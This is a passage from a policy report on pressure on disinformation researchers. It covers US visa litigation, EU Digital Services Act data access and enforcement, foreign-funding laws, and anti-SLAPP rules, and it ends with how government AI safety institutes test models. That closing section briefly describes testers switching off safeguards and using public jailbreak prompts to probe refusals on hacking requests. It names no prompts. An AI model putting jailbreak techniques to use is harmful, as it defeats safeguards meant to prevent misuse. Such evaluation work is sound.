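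The government can still refuse a visa or deport someone on grounds unrelated to protected speech, and Boasberg did not review any individual decision, including the five bans. He also refused the coalition's request for an order against retaliation, because with the policy suspended he saw no concrete threat. The coalition may ask again if one appears. Nicole Schneidman of Protect Democracy, one of the groups representing the coalition, was therefore too optimistic when she said in a statement published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that researchers could now work "without the fear of retaliatory visa denials or deportations".

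For almost four months, the two sides disputed the exact scope of Boasberg's ruling in favour of the researchers. In one passage he says that a stay would prevent only uses of the policy that probably violate the First Amendment, but he ends by staying the policy without that qualification. The coalition asked him to clarify the order on 17 August, and the government opposed the request. He granted it in part on 1 October and ruled on the rest on 4 November. The list of filings in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* describes the November order as confirming that "paragraph 8" is within the stay, but doesn't name the document that contains the paragraph. The list shows no appeal up to 4 November.

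Researchers who already live in the United States have the most legal protection. In August 2026 the court in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio*, a suit by a student newspaper and a foreign student, stressed that freedom of speech "belongs to the people" and is not the government's to take. But someone whom the government has already begun to deport may find it harder to get a hearing than the coalition did, because the coalition is an organisation and cannot be deported. Earlier in 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Mahmoud Khalil, whom the government had detained and was trying to deport, had to wait to raise his legal objections until he could appeal against any final removal order.

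Researchers abroad benefit because consular officers cannot apply the policy while the stay lasts. But Boasberg did not order the State Department to admit anyone or to reconsider past refusals. Foreign officials benefit least, because he accepted that the government may act against those who use state power to suppress Americans' speech.

Boasberg found only that the coalition was likely to win, and he could reach a different conclusion on a fuller record. He has yet to decide whether the policy is unconstitutionally vague or whether Rubio's warnings were themselves coercive. His ruling concerns only immigration measures, but the State Department promised in its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 to counter "censorship" of Americans with financial sanctions as well as visa restrictions.

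## Do European platform rules free researchers or tie them to regulators?

In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined X partly because it found that the company had kept researchers from public posts that the Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles them to study. Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers apply to the company for public data but need a national regulator's approval for non-public data. Researchers have obtained little data under the law so far. By mid-September 2026, more than ten months after the non-public route opened, regulators had not approved any applications.

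### The two routes

Article 40 covers only platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as "very large", meaning that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses them each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that nearly half of the designated companies are not American. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox.

A very large platform must give researchers prompt access to anything the public can see on its service, in real time where technically possible. Both academics and staff of non-profits can qualify, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it to study a "systemic risk" in the EU. Researchers apply directly to the platform. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that it cannot apply for them.

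The company therefore handles applications from people who may want to criticise it. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, described the results in a lecture summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). She said that platforms disagree about which data are public, run very different application procedures and do not always answer researchers' questions.

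The non-public route lets researchers request data on what a platform showed individual users, how its recommendation system works, which posts its moderators acted on and what happened when it tested a new feature. Platforms resisted this part of the law, arguing that the data were sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. Weller pointed out that the same companies sell data. But the worry about researchers has some basis, because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through an academic's quiz app.

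### One application from start to finish

Suppose a political scientist at a university in Madrid wants to know whether TikTok showed young voters more false claims about polling dates than it showed older voters. To get data under Article 40 of the DSA, she has to connect her question to a systemic risk. The DSA's list includes the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, civic discourse, public security, public health and children. Her study fits under elections. She could also propose to test whether TikTok's measures against such a risk work. She could not use Article 40 to study why some jokes spread faster than others, unless she linked them to a risk.

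She must then check whether public data would be enough. If not, she can consult the data catalogue that TikTok has to publish. She can also request data it doesn't list, which matters because Weller found the platforms' catalogues superficial.

TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator will decide. She can apply to it through an EU portal, or send the application to the Spanish regulator, which will make a first assessment that the Irish one may reject. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, requires her to supply:

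- proof that she belongs to a research organisation, such as an employment contract
- a declaration that she has no commercial interests relevant to the project
- the name of each funder, with the amount and duration of its support, including grants she is still waiting to hear about
- an explanation of why she needs these data for these dates, and why a smaller set would not do
- a plan for keeping the data secure and protecting users' privacy
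- a commitment to publish her results free of charge.

The EU requires researchers who seek platform data to be independent of commercial interests, mainly to keep out companies that want a competitor's data. It does not require them to be independent of governments, so a researcher whose project depends on a ministry's grant can qualify if she discloses it.

If the Irish regulator approves, it grants her "vetted researcher" status for this project alone and sends TikTok a binding request for the data. The regulator also decides how she will access the data. It may require her to run her analysis on a secure system that doesn't let her take a copy. It may also consider a proposed non-disclosure agreement between her and TikTok, which could matter a good deal when she publishes.

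TikTok can ask for changes only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, such as trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative. Commercial harm does not automatically justify a refusal, though it can lead to tighter security conditions. If TikTok disagrees with the regulator's answer, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, and either side can go to court at any time.

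| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Irish regulator | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for changes | TikTok | 15 days |
| Rule on the changes | Irish regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | TikTok | 5 working days |
| Appoint a mediator | Irish regulator and TikTok | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Irish regulator and TikTok, if the regulator agrees to take part | 40 working days |

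If every stage takes its full time, the process lasts almost eight months, not counting extensions or lawsuits. That makes it nearly useless for studying an election as it happens. The Election Integrity Partnership began 100 days before the 2020 US election. Eighty working days are 112 calendar days, so if its researchers had needed this kind of approval, they could still have been waiting on election day.

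Once a researcher has access to TikTok's data, TikTok may not restrict the software she uses and must explain how it recorded the data. The company cannot veto her findings. The regulator can end her access if she stops meeting the conditions, but must hear her side first. As written, these terms are much better than those of Meta's 2020 election study, in which the company helped choose the questions.

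### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

The portal opened on 28 October 2025. That day, Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague, who work at two Dutch universities, applied for TikTok data on hidden political advertising by influencers during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, finding that they had not met five of the seven conditions (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

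The researchers failed to prove their status, although both universities employed them full time. Their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply. They then learned that the Dutch assessment was only an opinion and that the decision fell under Irish law. The regulator also asked for more information about their independence from commercial interests, data security, choice of data and publication plans.

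Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They prepared the application like a grant proposal, but it was a legal request that somebody might challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. A large university can do that more easily than a small institute, so the procedure may favour well-funded institutions even if the regulator treats everyone alike.

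The Commission had opened its own investigation into TikTok and the Romanian election in December 2024, so their case does not suggest that the regulator disliked the topic. If regulators were using Article 40 to commission helpful research, this project would have been an obvious one to approve.

By 19 May 2026 national regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The 80 working days would have ended around the second week of September even for an application filed that day. On 16 September Weller said that regulators had approved no applications. They had therefore refused or delayed every application from the first seven months, unless the applicants had withdrawn. Weller said that regulators go through several rounds of questions before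 they consider approval.

Ireland is a bottleneck. Its regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles applications for 15 of the 25 services listed at the time of its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). It had not yet published its guidance when Goanta and Iamnitchi applied, and by December 2026 it was on a third version. Some of the delay probably comes from a new procedure and a short-staffed office, but researchers still lose months.

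### The cases against X, Meta and TikTok

So far, the Commission has enforced Article 40 only for public data. It opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and two years later announced a €120 million fine, its first for breaking the DSA. X's terms of service banned scraping, the automated collection of posts, even by researchers legally entitled to the data. Pingen (2026) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's application process put further obstacles in their way. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and its inadequate public archive of advertisements. The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the archive and researchers' access.

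X's companies filed two court challenges on 16 February 2026, and Elon Musk appears to have filed a third. The challenges do not suspend X's duty to comply, but a few weeks later EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels non-profit that supports disinformation researchers, saw no sign that the Commission was insisting on compliance.

In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also made it too hard for researchers to get public data. Preliminary findings are accusations that the companies can answer, and neither case had led to a fine by early December 2026. Meta has settled separate charges from the same month, about how users report illegal posts and contest moderation decisions, by making the binding promises described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Commission also told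 TikTok in November 2026 to change its recommendation feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), but that case is not about research.

The Meta and TikTok cases are slow, but not unusually so. The Commission fined X 17 months after issuing preliminary findings against it, and by December 2026 about 13 months had passed since the preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. AliExpress, the Chinese-owned marketplace, avoided a decision on researcher access by making commitments.

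Researchers have also gone to court. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, sued X for public data about the Hungarian election of April 2026, and in February a Berlin court ordered X to provide it. EU DisinfoLab took the ruling as confirmation that civil society can enforce the DSA in national courts. This court did allow it, but Peers, in an October 2026 update, still considered it unsettled whether private parties can enforce the DSA. The answer matters for independence because a researcher who can sue does not need to persuade the Commission to take up her case.

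### Do regulators steer the research?

A regulator that opens a company's records also decides who may read them and for what purpose. *Data Access for Researchers*, from CELE, a free-expression research centre in Argentina, argues that requiring research to address systemic risks reduces "the universe of possible research". It predicts that applicants will interpret the risks creatively to get the data they want, which would leave regulators to decide how broadly to interpret the risk categories.

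The restriction need not favour one side. Freedom of expression is a fundamental right, so a researcher could apply to study whether platforms remove too many lawful posts. Once regulators begin approving projects, outsiders can compare how they treat such applications with how they treat applications to study false claims. Regulators must publish a summary of each approved request, which will help, but a fair comparison would also need information about the refusals.

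Critics also object that authorities can use research as evidence. The Commission's rules for Article 40 describe researchers' findings as potentially "valuable input for the enforcement" of the DSA. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, one of the five Europeans Rubio barred from the United States, told a European Parliament committee in February 2026 that the law relies structurally on evidence from civil society and researchers. A finding against a platform can therefore contribute to a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover.

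Regulators can use research in enforcement without making it less accurate, as food regulators do with academic studies. But researchers who hope for access, grants or influence may choose questions the regulator wants answered. The DSA limits this risk by having national regulators make most decisions about access to non-public data while the Commission imposes the largest fines. The separation is incomplete, though, because they all work together on a joint board.

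Trusted flaggers have a closer tie to the state. A national regulator certifies these organisations as expert in finding illegal content. Platforms must give their reports priority but still decide whether a post is illegal. Flaggers must publish a report on their work each year. The law requires them to be independent of platforms but not of governments. Ireland certified its central bank in April 2025, and later added a Jewish community body, a music rights organisation and an internet hotline, according to Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*. EU DisinfoLab reports that Hungary's regulator appointed its own hotline as the country's only trusted flagger. This did not formally break the rules, but it lets one authority certify, run and supervise the flagger.

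Most trusted flaggers are not researchers, and some, such as banks reporting scams, have little to do with political speech. But HateAid, which became a trusted flagger in Germany in 2025, also publishes research and campaigns on online abuse. American critics had to argue from emails and tickets that the Election Integrity Partnership acted for the state, whereas the state's role in the trusted flagger system is official. This makes the European arrangement more open and easier to challenge, but it also makes it harder for flaggers to present themselves as outsiders.

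German critics had an early reason for concern in October 2024, when the national regulator announced its first trusted flagger and its president said that platforms could now quickly remove illegal content, hate and fake news. Much hateful or false speech is lawful, and the agency had to clarify that it meant only illegal posts.

### The House reports and the replies to them

Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee have made the broadest case against the EU's Digital Services Act. In *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), they argued that it restricts Americans' speech because platforms prefer to apply one set of moderation rules everywhere. Their best-known example was a hypothetical exercise from a European Commission workshop for platforms in May 2025, whose materials treated the sentence "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The committee's second report,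 in February 2026, used documents subpoenaed from the companies to trace the Commission's pressure on them back about a decade, to formally voluntary codes of conduct.

The Commission replies that the DSA does not require platforms to remove lawful posts and leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU and national laws. This is correct about individual posts, but the Act also requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and civic discourse, and lawful posts can contribute to those risks. A platform might therefore show such posts to fewer people without any official ordering it to. The House reports are better evidence of that pressure than of its effects, because platforms also change their rules to satisfy advertisers and users, and for their own reasons. A workshop exercise can show how some officials think without ordering platforms to do anything.

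On 28 January 2026 the committee published the Commission's decision against X and called it "the EU's full secret censorship decision". Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, reply that this was the latest attempt to portray all EU digital regulation as censorship. They are right about the decision, in which the Commission penalised X for a misleading badge, a poor advertising archive and restricting researchers' access to data. Better access for researchers would also let critics of moderation check the platforms' conduct.

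The word "secret" was fairer, because the Commission had marked the document for distribution only to those who needed to know. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* describes a general presumption against disclosing the evidence in such cases. The Commission did not publish the 181-page decision until months after the committee had, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*. Earlier publication would have made the charge of censorship easier to rebut.

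Secrecy had also protected the people who supplied evidence. The committee's version was inconsistently redacted, and EU DisinfoLab reports that its release affected civil society contributors, including AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. Some of these researchers had given evidence to a European regulator without expecting a US congressional committee to publish it. After the visa bans of December 2025, they had reason to worry about how the US government might use the information. At the February hearing in the European Parliament, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index urged the Commission to expand researchers' access under Article 40, with infrastructure that could withstand sanctions.

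### American pressure on enforcement

The Trump administration has tied its objections to trade. In August 2025 the president threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. In November Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. Eleven days after the fine on X, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named SAP, Spotify and Mistral among the possible targets. The State Department has also been developing a website, freedom.gov, to show Europeans content that their national laws restrict.

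DSA fines have so far fallen mostly on Chinese-owned companies, which does not fit the administration's complaint that the EU uses regulation to take money from successful American ones. The fines reached €870 million by December 2026, and 86% of that fell on the marketplaces AliExpress and Temu, according to Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*. X, fined €120 million, is the only American company the Commission has fined under the DSA. In 2026, litigation in New Mexico alone led to penalties and other remedies against Meta worth almost $26 billion.

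The same figures could mean that the threats worked, since none of the €750 million in fines that the Commission imposed in 2026 fell on an American company. But the Commission was also turning its attention to marketplaces and child safety, which would produce a similar pattern. It designated several more American services as very large in 2026 and obtained binding commitments from Meta, neither of which looks like retreat. It also fined X after the threats of August and November. Nobody outside the Commission can tell whether officials reduced or postponed a fine to avoid a trade dispute.

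Scott reports that senior Commission officials recently told civil society organisations to expect a smaller role in specific cases, because the Commission wants to do more of the investigating itself as it prepares for appeals. Scott considers this the opposite of what transparency requires. Researchers will have less influence over enforcement, but critics will find it harder to call them the regulator's investigators.

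On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week consultation on the DSA, including the role of outside groups. Much of it falls over the Christmas holidays. Scott expects the Commission to conclude that the law works well, partly because officials may mistake any criticism for an American-style attack. If it does, researchers, who mostly support the law, will have trouble getting the approval process fixed.

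### Britain's unused power and America's missing one

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, demand information from companies, but gives researchers no right to it. The Act also required Ofcom to examine researchers' access. In July 2025 Ofcom reported that this access was limited and set out three options: clarify the existing law, place new duties on platforms with a regulator as backstop, or create an independent intermediary to manage access.

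The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the technology secretary to make regulations requiring platforms to give information to independent online safety researchers. The power has no effect until a minister uses it, and none had by the end of 2025. The Act also leaves more to the government than the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets the conditions for vetted researchers in the law. A British minister would decide who qualifies, what they can ask for and who handles disputes, and a later minister could change those terms with new regulations.

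The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 40, since Congress has not passed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. American academics can still apply under the European rules, because vetted researchers do not have to live in the EU. They must study risks in the EU and meet its privacy rules if personal data leave Europe. For example, an American can apply to the regulator in Dublin for TikTok's internal records on a European election.

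## How do European governments treat the watchdogs they fund and the ones that criticise them?

The Digital Services Act gives European researchers a right to data but no money to analyse it. Many of them get funding from national governments or from the European Commission, which also enforces the Act against the largest platforms. Some publicly funded groups have also come under official pressure at home. In May 2025, Latvia's anti-corruption bureau asked Re:Baltica, a non-profit newsroom that has worked on an EU-funded project, how it chose its stories.

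### Who pays, and who decides

In 2020 the Commission set up the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers, academics and media educators run by the European University Institute in Florence. The first contract was worth €2.5 million, and the Commission then gave more than €11 million to the first eight regional hubs. For the Baltic hub, Re:Baltica studied how TikTok became a channel for pro-Kremlin narratives. The hub's summary (BECID, 2025) contrasts Latvia, where the security service opened criminal cases, with the softer approaches of Estonia and Lithuania.

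Academics with larger projects can apply to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which has about €93.5 billion for all fields from 2021 to 2027. Disinformation research gets a very small part of that. The Commission writes the calls for proposals with a committee of national governments, outside experts score the applications, and the Commission or one of its agencies signs the grant.

Researchers with Commission grants do not need its approval to publish, and they must state that their views are not necessarily the EU's. EDMO's governing bodies are formally independent of public authorities. The standard grant agreement does not list a change in the Commission's political priorities as grounds for ending a project, unlike the clause that American agencies used in 2025. The Commission has more influence at the start of a project, because its calls for proposals define the topics.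 Grantees therefore keep control of their findings but lose some control over their research questions, much as the academics in Meta's 2020 election study did.

In November 2025 the Commission presented the European Democracy Shield, a plan that promises more support for EDMO and a European network of fact-checkers. The plan has no budget of its own, so most of the money would have to come from the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, in which the Commission has proposed €8.6 billion for AgoraEU, a programme for culture, media and civil society. EU DisinfoLab is campaigning for part of the AgoraEU money to go to independent evidence-gathering, which would benefit groups like itself. It also points out that the proposal covers abusive lawsuits against journalists but has no broader safeguards for civil society groups that defend EU law.

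National programmes can bring researchers closer to the state. France's 2026 to 2030 strategy against foreign digital interference strengthens VIGINUM, an agency that answers to the prime minister's office and detects foreign influence campaigns online. The strategy also promises co-operation with civil society. An outside group that works with VIGINUM may get useful leads, but opponents can more easily describe that group as part of the government.

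### The dispute in the European Parliament

The argument over EU money for non-governmental organisations began with environmental groups. In early 2025 members of the centre-right European People's Party, the largest party group in the European Parliament, complained that the Commission was paying environmental groups to lobby for its policies. In April the Commission acknowledged that some work programmes attached to its grants had included undue lobbying. The European Court of Auditors reported the same month that non-profits had received €7.4 billion for EU internal policies between 2021 and 2023, and that public information about the money was patchy. In June the centre-right and parties further to the right agreed to set up a working group to examine the grant contracts, over the objections of the left and the liberals.

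MCC Brussels, a think tank backed by a Hungarian foundation that Viktor Orbán's government endowed, applied the same criticism to disinformation research. It counted almost €650 million in EU spending on projects against disinformation and hate speech, which range from university psychology to campaigning. The criticism is partly fair for groups that help enforce the DSA, because the Commission may be paying organisations that supply it with evidence and also press for stricter enforcement. The Commission could address much of this criticism without cutting the research, by publishing the contracts and refusing to pay for lobbying.

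The Parliament is also divided over the Democracy Shield. Its members had proposed 1,655 amendments to a committee's draft report on the plan by February 2026, according to EU DisinfoLab.

### How a foreign-funding law works

A typical foreign-funding law requires an organisation whose income from abroad passes a certain amount or share to register, report its donors and often print an official label on its website and publications. Inspectors can check its records, and the state can fine it for refusing. Governments argue that voters should know when foreigners are paying for political argument. This aim is fair because foreign states do buy influence secretly, which disinformation researchers spend much of their time trying to expose.

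Being labelled a foreign agent can hurt an organisation even if it has broken no rule. Telex's *A farewell to Hungary's most harmful state institution* (2026), an opinion piece by a news site that the Hungarian government had targeted, explains that companies will hesitate to advertise in a paper with this label because they might face retaliation, and that people become less willing to give the paper information. Telex has an interest in this account, but Media Matters described similar losses after the Federal Trade Commission's demand.

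In 2017 Hungary passed a law requiring non-profits that received more than 7.2 million forints a year from abroad, then a little over €20,000, to register and describe themselves as foreign-supported. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that transparency could be a legitimate aim but ruled against the law because it treated foreign money as suspect regardless of what the organisation did.

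### Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office

In December 2023 Orbán's government tried again, creating the Sovereignty Protection Office with the stated aim of protecting Hungary from foreign political interference, according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026). The opposition's candidate for prime minister had disclosed foreign support for the 2022 election campaign, so the government could point to an actual case. But that case concerned party finance, and the office's powers went far beyond parties.

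Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office could investigate anyone it suspected of serving foreign interests, require their co-operation, and publish its conclusions. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) reports that the office used these powers against Transparency International Hungary and the investigative newsroom Átlátszó, and lists academics with foreign funding among those the government had meant it to target.

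Telex says the office often presented information that newsrooms had already published, such as their EU and American grants, as revelations. Telex's own funding reports were more detailed than the law required. If this is right, the office told voters little about funding that they could not already find out. The government does not seem to have used the office's reports to make policy, since the minister who ran Orbán's own office admitted several times that he had not read them.

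The Commission took Hungary to the Court of Justice. In February 2026 Juliane Kokott, an advocate general who advises the court, concluded that the law broke EU rules on services, data protection, free expression and association. According to the summary of her opinion in *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026), the threat of an investigation and a stigmatising report could lead journalists and publishers to censor themselves. Her opinion did not bind the court, which had not ruled by the time Hungary abolished the office.

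A bill introduced in May 2025 would have gone further by letting the government list organisations that would then need official permission to accept foreign money. The bill disappeared from parliament's agenda that June without an official explanation, though Orbán and others promised to return to it.

They never had the chance, because Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in April 2026. Parliament removed the office from the constitution on 15 June and voted 135 to 44 to abolish it on 30 June. The law was published that night (Windisch, 2026, *Délelőtt megszavazták, éjjel kihirdették*). The justice ministry took over the office's assets but not its functions.

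The new law describes the office's true purpose as putting political pressure on citizens, organisations and the press, according to Népszava's *Döntött a parlament, megszűnik a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal* (2026). That is a new majority's judgement of its opponents' institution. Kokott's opinion is better evidence because she wrote it before the election and had no stake in the result.

### Slovakia and Georgia

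Robert Fico's government in Slovakia proposed labelling non-profits that received foreign money, and later proposed treating some of them as lobbyists. It dropped both ideas before parliament passed a milder law in April 2025, which required non-profits to file an extra annual statement about their income and the people behind them. The government presented the law as an ordinary transparency measure. Opponents called it a "Russian law", after the foreign-agent rules that Russia has used against critics since 2012. The law was much weaker than the Russian rules, but Slovakia's Constitutional Court still struck it down in December 2025.

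Georgia, a candidate for EU membership, has gone much further. In May 2024, despite mass protests and a presidential veto, its parliament passed a law requiring non-profits and media that get more than 20% of their income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". Most Georgian watchdogs depend on foreign donors because few Georgians can afford to support them, so the law covered nearly the whole sector. Many groups refused to register.

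Georgia's government then added a second law, in force since May 2025, with prison sentences of up to five years. It described the law as a copy of the American Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The wording is similar, but American prosecutors have mostly used that act against people who lobby for foreign governments. Georgia also required foreign donors to get the government's consent before giving a grant, which lets officials stop a project before it starts.

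In August 2025 Georgian prosecutors froze the bank accounts of seven non-profits, including ISFED, an election monitor that had also tracked disinformation on Facebook. The freeze was part of an investigation into alleged sabotage connected with street protests, not a penalty under the foreign-agent laws, but it still left ISFED's staff unable to use the money.

### Would a simpler disclosure rule be enough?

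If a government only wants voters to know who funds campaigns on public questions, it could require every organisation that runs them to publish its large donors, domestic and foreign. MCC Brussels and Transparency International would then have to meet the same disclosure requirements, and the government would not need to label organisations or have an agency decide whose interests they serve.

Such a rule would not uncover secret funding, because an organisation that hides Russian money can also leave it off a form. But a foreign-agent register has the same weakness. Police and financial regulators can follow bank transfers, and they need evidence of a particular offence before they act.

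Disclosure can also expose donors to reprisals. Telex reports that in 2018 a magazine run by Tamás Lánczi, who later became president of the Sovereignty Protection Office, published a list of supposed "mercenaries" of the financier George Soros. A high disclosure threshold would protect small donors, but not the few large ones that many research groups depend on.

In December 2023, the Commission proposed a narrower rule that would require people to register if non-EU governments pay them to influence policy in the EU. The rule would cover work done for a foreign government, so a university with a research grant from an American foundation would normally have nothing to declare. Many non-profits still opposed it, fearing that governments like Georgia's would cite it to defend their own laws. Together, the two rules would meet the stated need for transparency with much less harm than Hungary's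 office or Georgia's laws.

### An inquiry in Latvia, a smear in Poland and a lawsuit in France

The Latvian inquiry was much milder than anything in Hungary. On 14 and 15 May 2025, about three weeks before municipal elections, the anti-corruption bureau, KNAB, wrote to Re:Baltica and the news agency LETA. According to the European Federation of Journalists' *Latvia* (2025), KNAB asked who had paid for certain articles, how the editors had chosen the parties and interviewees, and who had co-ordinated the work. It also asked Re:Baltica what it planned to publish next. Both newsrooms replied that such choices were a matter of editorial freedom.

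KNAB said it had received complaints about hidden campaigning, which it has a duty to investigate, and denied that it was evaluating content. Its guidance, *Informatīvais materiāls par priekšvēlēšanu aģitācijas ierobežojumiem* (2018), defines campaigning as advertising a party or candidate with a direct or indirect call to vote for or against them. KNAB needed to ask about money to find out whether a party had secretly bought an article. It had much less reason to ask about interviewees, and it gave no reason for asking about future stories. Still, it sent similar letters to a national news agency, which makes it less likely that it was singling out Re:Baltica for its investigations.

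Poland's NASK, a public research institute supervised by the digital affairs ministry, monitored disinformation during the 2025 presidential election. Critics accused it of political bias and foreign allegiance. Some of them published researchers' faces, names and personal details, which led to what HIIG calls unprecedented harassment. HIIG says the attacks were co-ordinated but does not say by whom. The opposition had a legitimate interest in whether an institute under a government minister was treating all candidates fairly, but it could have pursued this without exposing individual employees.

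HIIG's French case is a defamation suit against a researcher who had spoken publicly about foreign influence networks in France. A court let the suit proceed, and the researcher eventually won. HIIG does not name the plaintiff or suggest that the French government was involved, so the case is evidence of pressure through the courts but not of government pressure.

### What the anti-SLAPP directive offers

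The EU adopted its directive against SLAPPs in April 2024 to make such suits cheaper to defend and riskier to bring. It protects people who speak on matters of public interest, including academics and researchers. A defendant can ask the court to:

- dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, with the claimant having to substantiate it
- make the claimant provide security for the costs of the case
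- order a claimant who has abused the process to pay the defendant's legal costs, and penalise the claimant
- refuse to enforce an abusive judgment from outside the EU.

People and organisations based in the EU can also seek compensation in their home courts if a claimant based outside the EU sues them abusively in a non-EU court. For example, if X brought such a case against a German non-profit in Texas, the non-profit could eventually seek compensation in Germany.

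The French version of the anti-SLAPP directive shows how much depends on national law. *Transposition de la directive anti-SLAPP en droit français* (Granchet, 2026) calls the French measures minimal. It reports that a decree of April 2026 lets judges order a claimant to advance money for the defence and gives these cases priority in the court calendar. But a justice ministry circular says a suit can count as abusive only if the claimant has lost, so a claimant who wins on one minor point might escape the sanctions.

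The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, because the EU's treaty power over civil procedure is limited to cross-border judicial co-operation (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *Directive (EU) 2024/1069*). It defines "cross-border" fairly broadly. A case is domestic only if both parties live in the country where the court sits and everything else relevant is there too, so a suit over a report on foreign influence might count as cross-border. Lithuania and Slovenia have extended the protection to purely domestic cases, but Sweden has not, according to *Challenges in the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026).

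Criminal cases are a larger gap. They made up 20% of the SLAPPs recorded in a 2025 report by CASE, a coalition of campaigners (cited in Komarova, *Austria*, 2026). French claimants often bring defamation cases in the criminal courts, where the new decree does not apply. The directive also excludes administrative matters, so it would not have helped Re:Baltica with KNAB's letters or Átlátszó with the Sovereignty Protection Office. It mainly protects against lawsuits by companies and wealthy individuals.

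Member states had until 7 May 2026 to put the Anti-SLAPP Directive into national law, but only seven had a final act by then (van Houtert and Pasqua, *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline*, 2026). On 15 July the Commission opened proceedings against 14 states, including Germany, Italy and Hungary, for not reporting complete measures (EAPIL, *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition*, 2026). Denmark is not bound by the directive, so 12 of the other 26 states had apparently reported complete measures.

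The total may have risen since, but Spain still had no law on 9 November, according to El Plural's *La Directiva Europea anti-SLAPP que España no ha llegado a transponer* (2026), and Austria had only a draft at the end of that month. Austria's draft goes beyond the directive by covering domestic as well as cross-border cases. However, the government had cut the maximum penalty for abusive claimants from 100 times the value of the claim to three times. In a letter on behalf of seven press freedom groups, Komarova warns that a rich claimant could just pay the reduced penalty.

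## How independent are government AI safety institutes?

Governments have far more control over an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models, than over a newsroom, because they employ the institute's staff, set its budget and can decide what it publishes. Latvia's anti-corruption bureau, by contrast, had to write to a newsroom to ask what it planned to publish. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told the American institute to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Britain's institute has kept publishing critical findings about American companies' models, although it has no stronger legal right to publish than the American institute does.

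### How an institute tests a model

The American and British institutes depend on voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 the American institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering tests before and after a model's public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The institute also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. Developers may give testers more than ordinary users get. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has received non-public tools and details of safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI.

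Testers measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the American institute, compared a Chinese model with American ones. In one test, the model receives a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Across 41 such flaws, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 57% of the possible steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. The testers used versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off, because a refusal would have hidden what the models could do.

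To test the safeguards, they sent each model 30 malicious requests about hacking. They then repeated the requests with the most effective of 30 public "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

An institute can send its findings to the developer, which may then fix the weaknesses before releasing the model. It can also publish the findings in full or in summary. Neither the American nor the British institute can block a model, so publication is one of the few ways it can put pressure on a developer that ignores a warning. Both have ordinary reasons to withhold some material. CAISI does not release several of its test sets, for example, and a developer that had the questions could train a model to answer them.

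### From "safety" to "standards"

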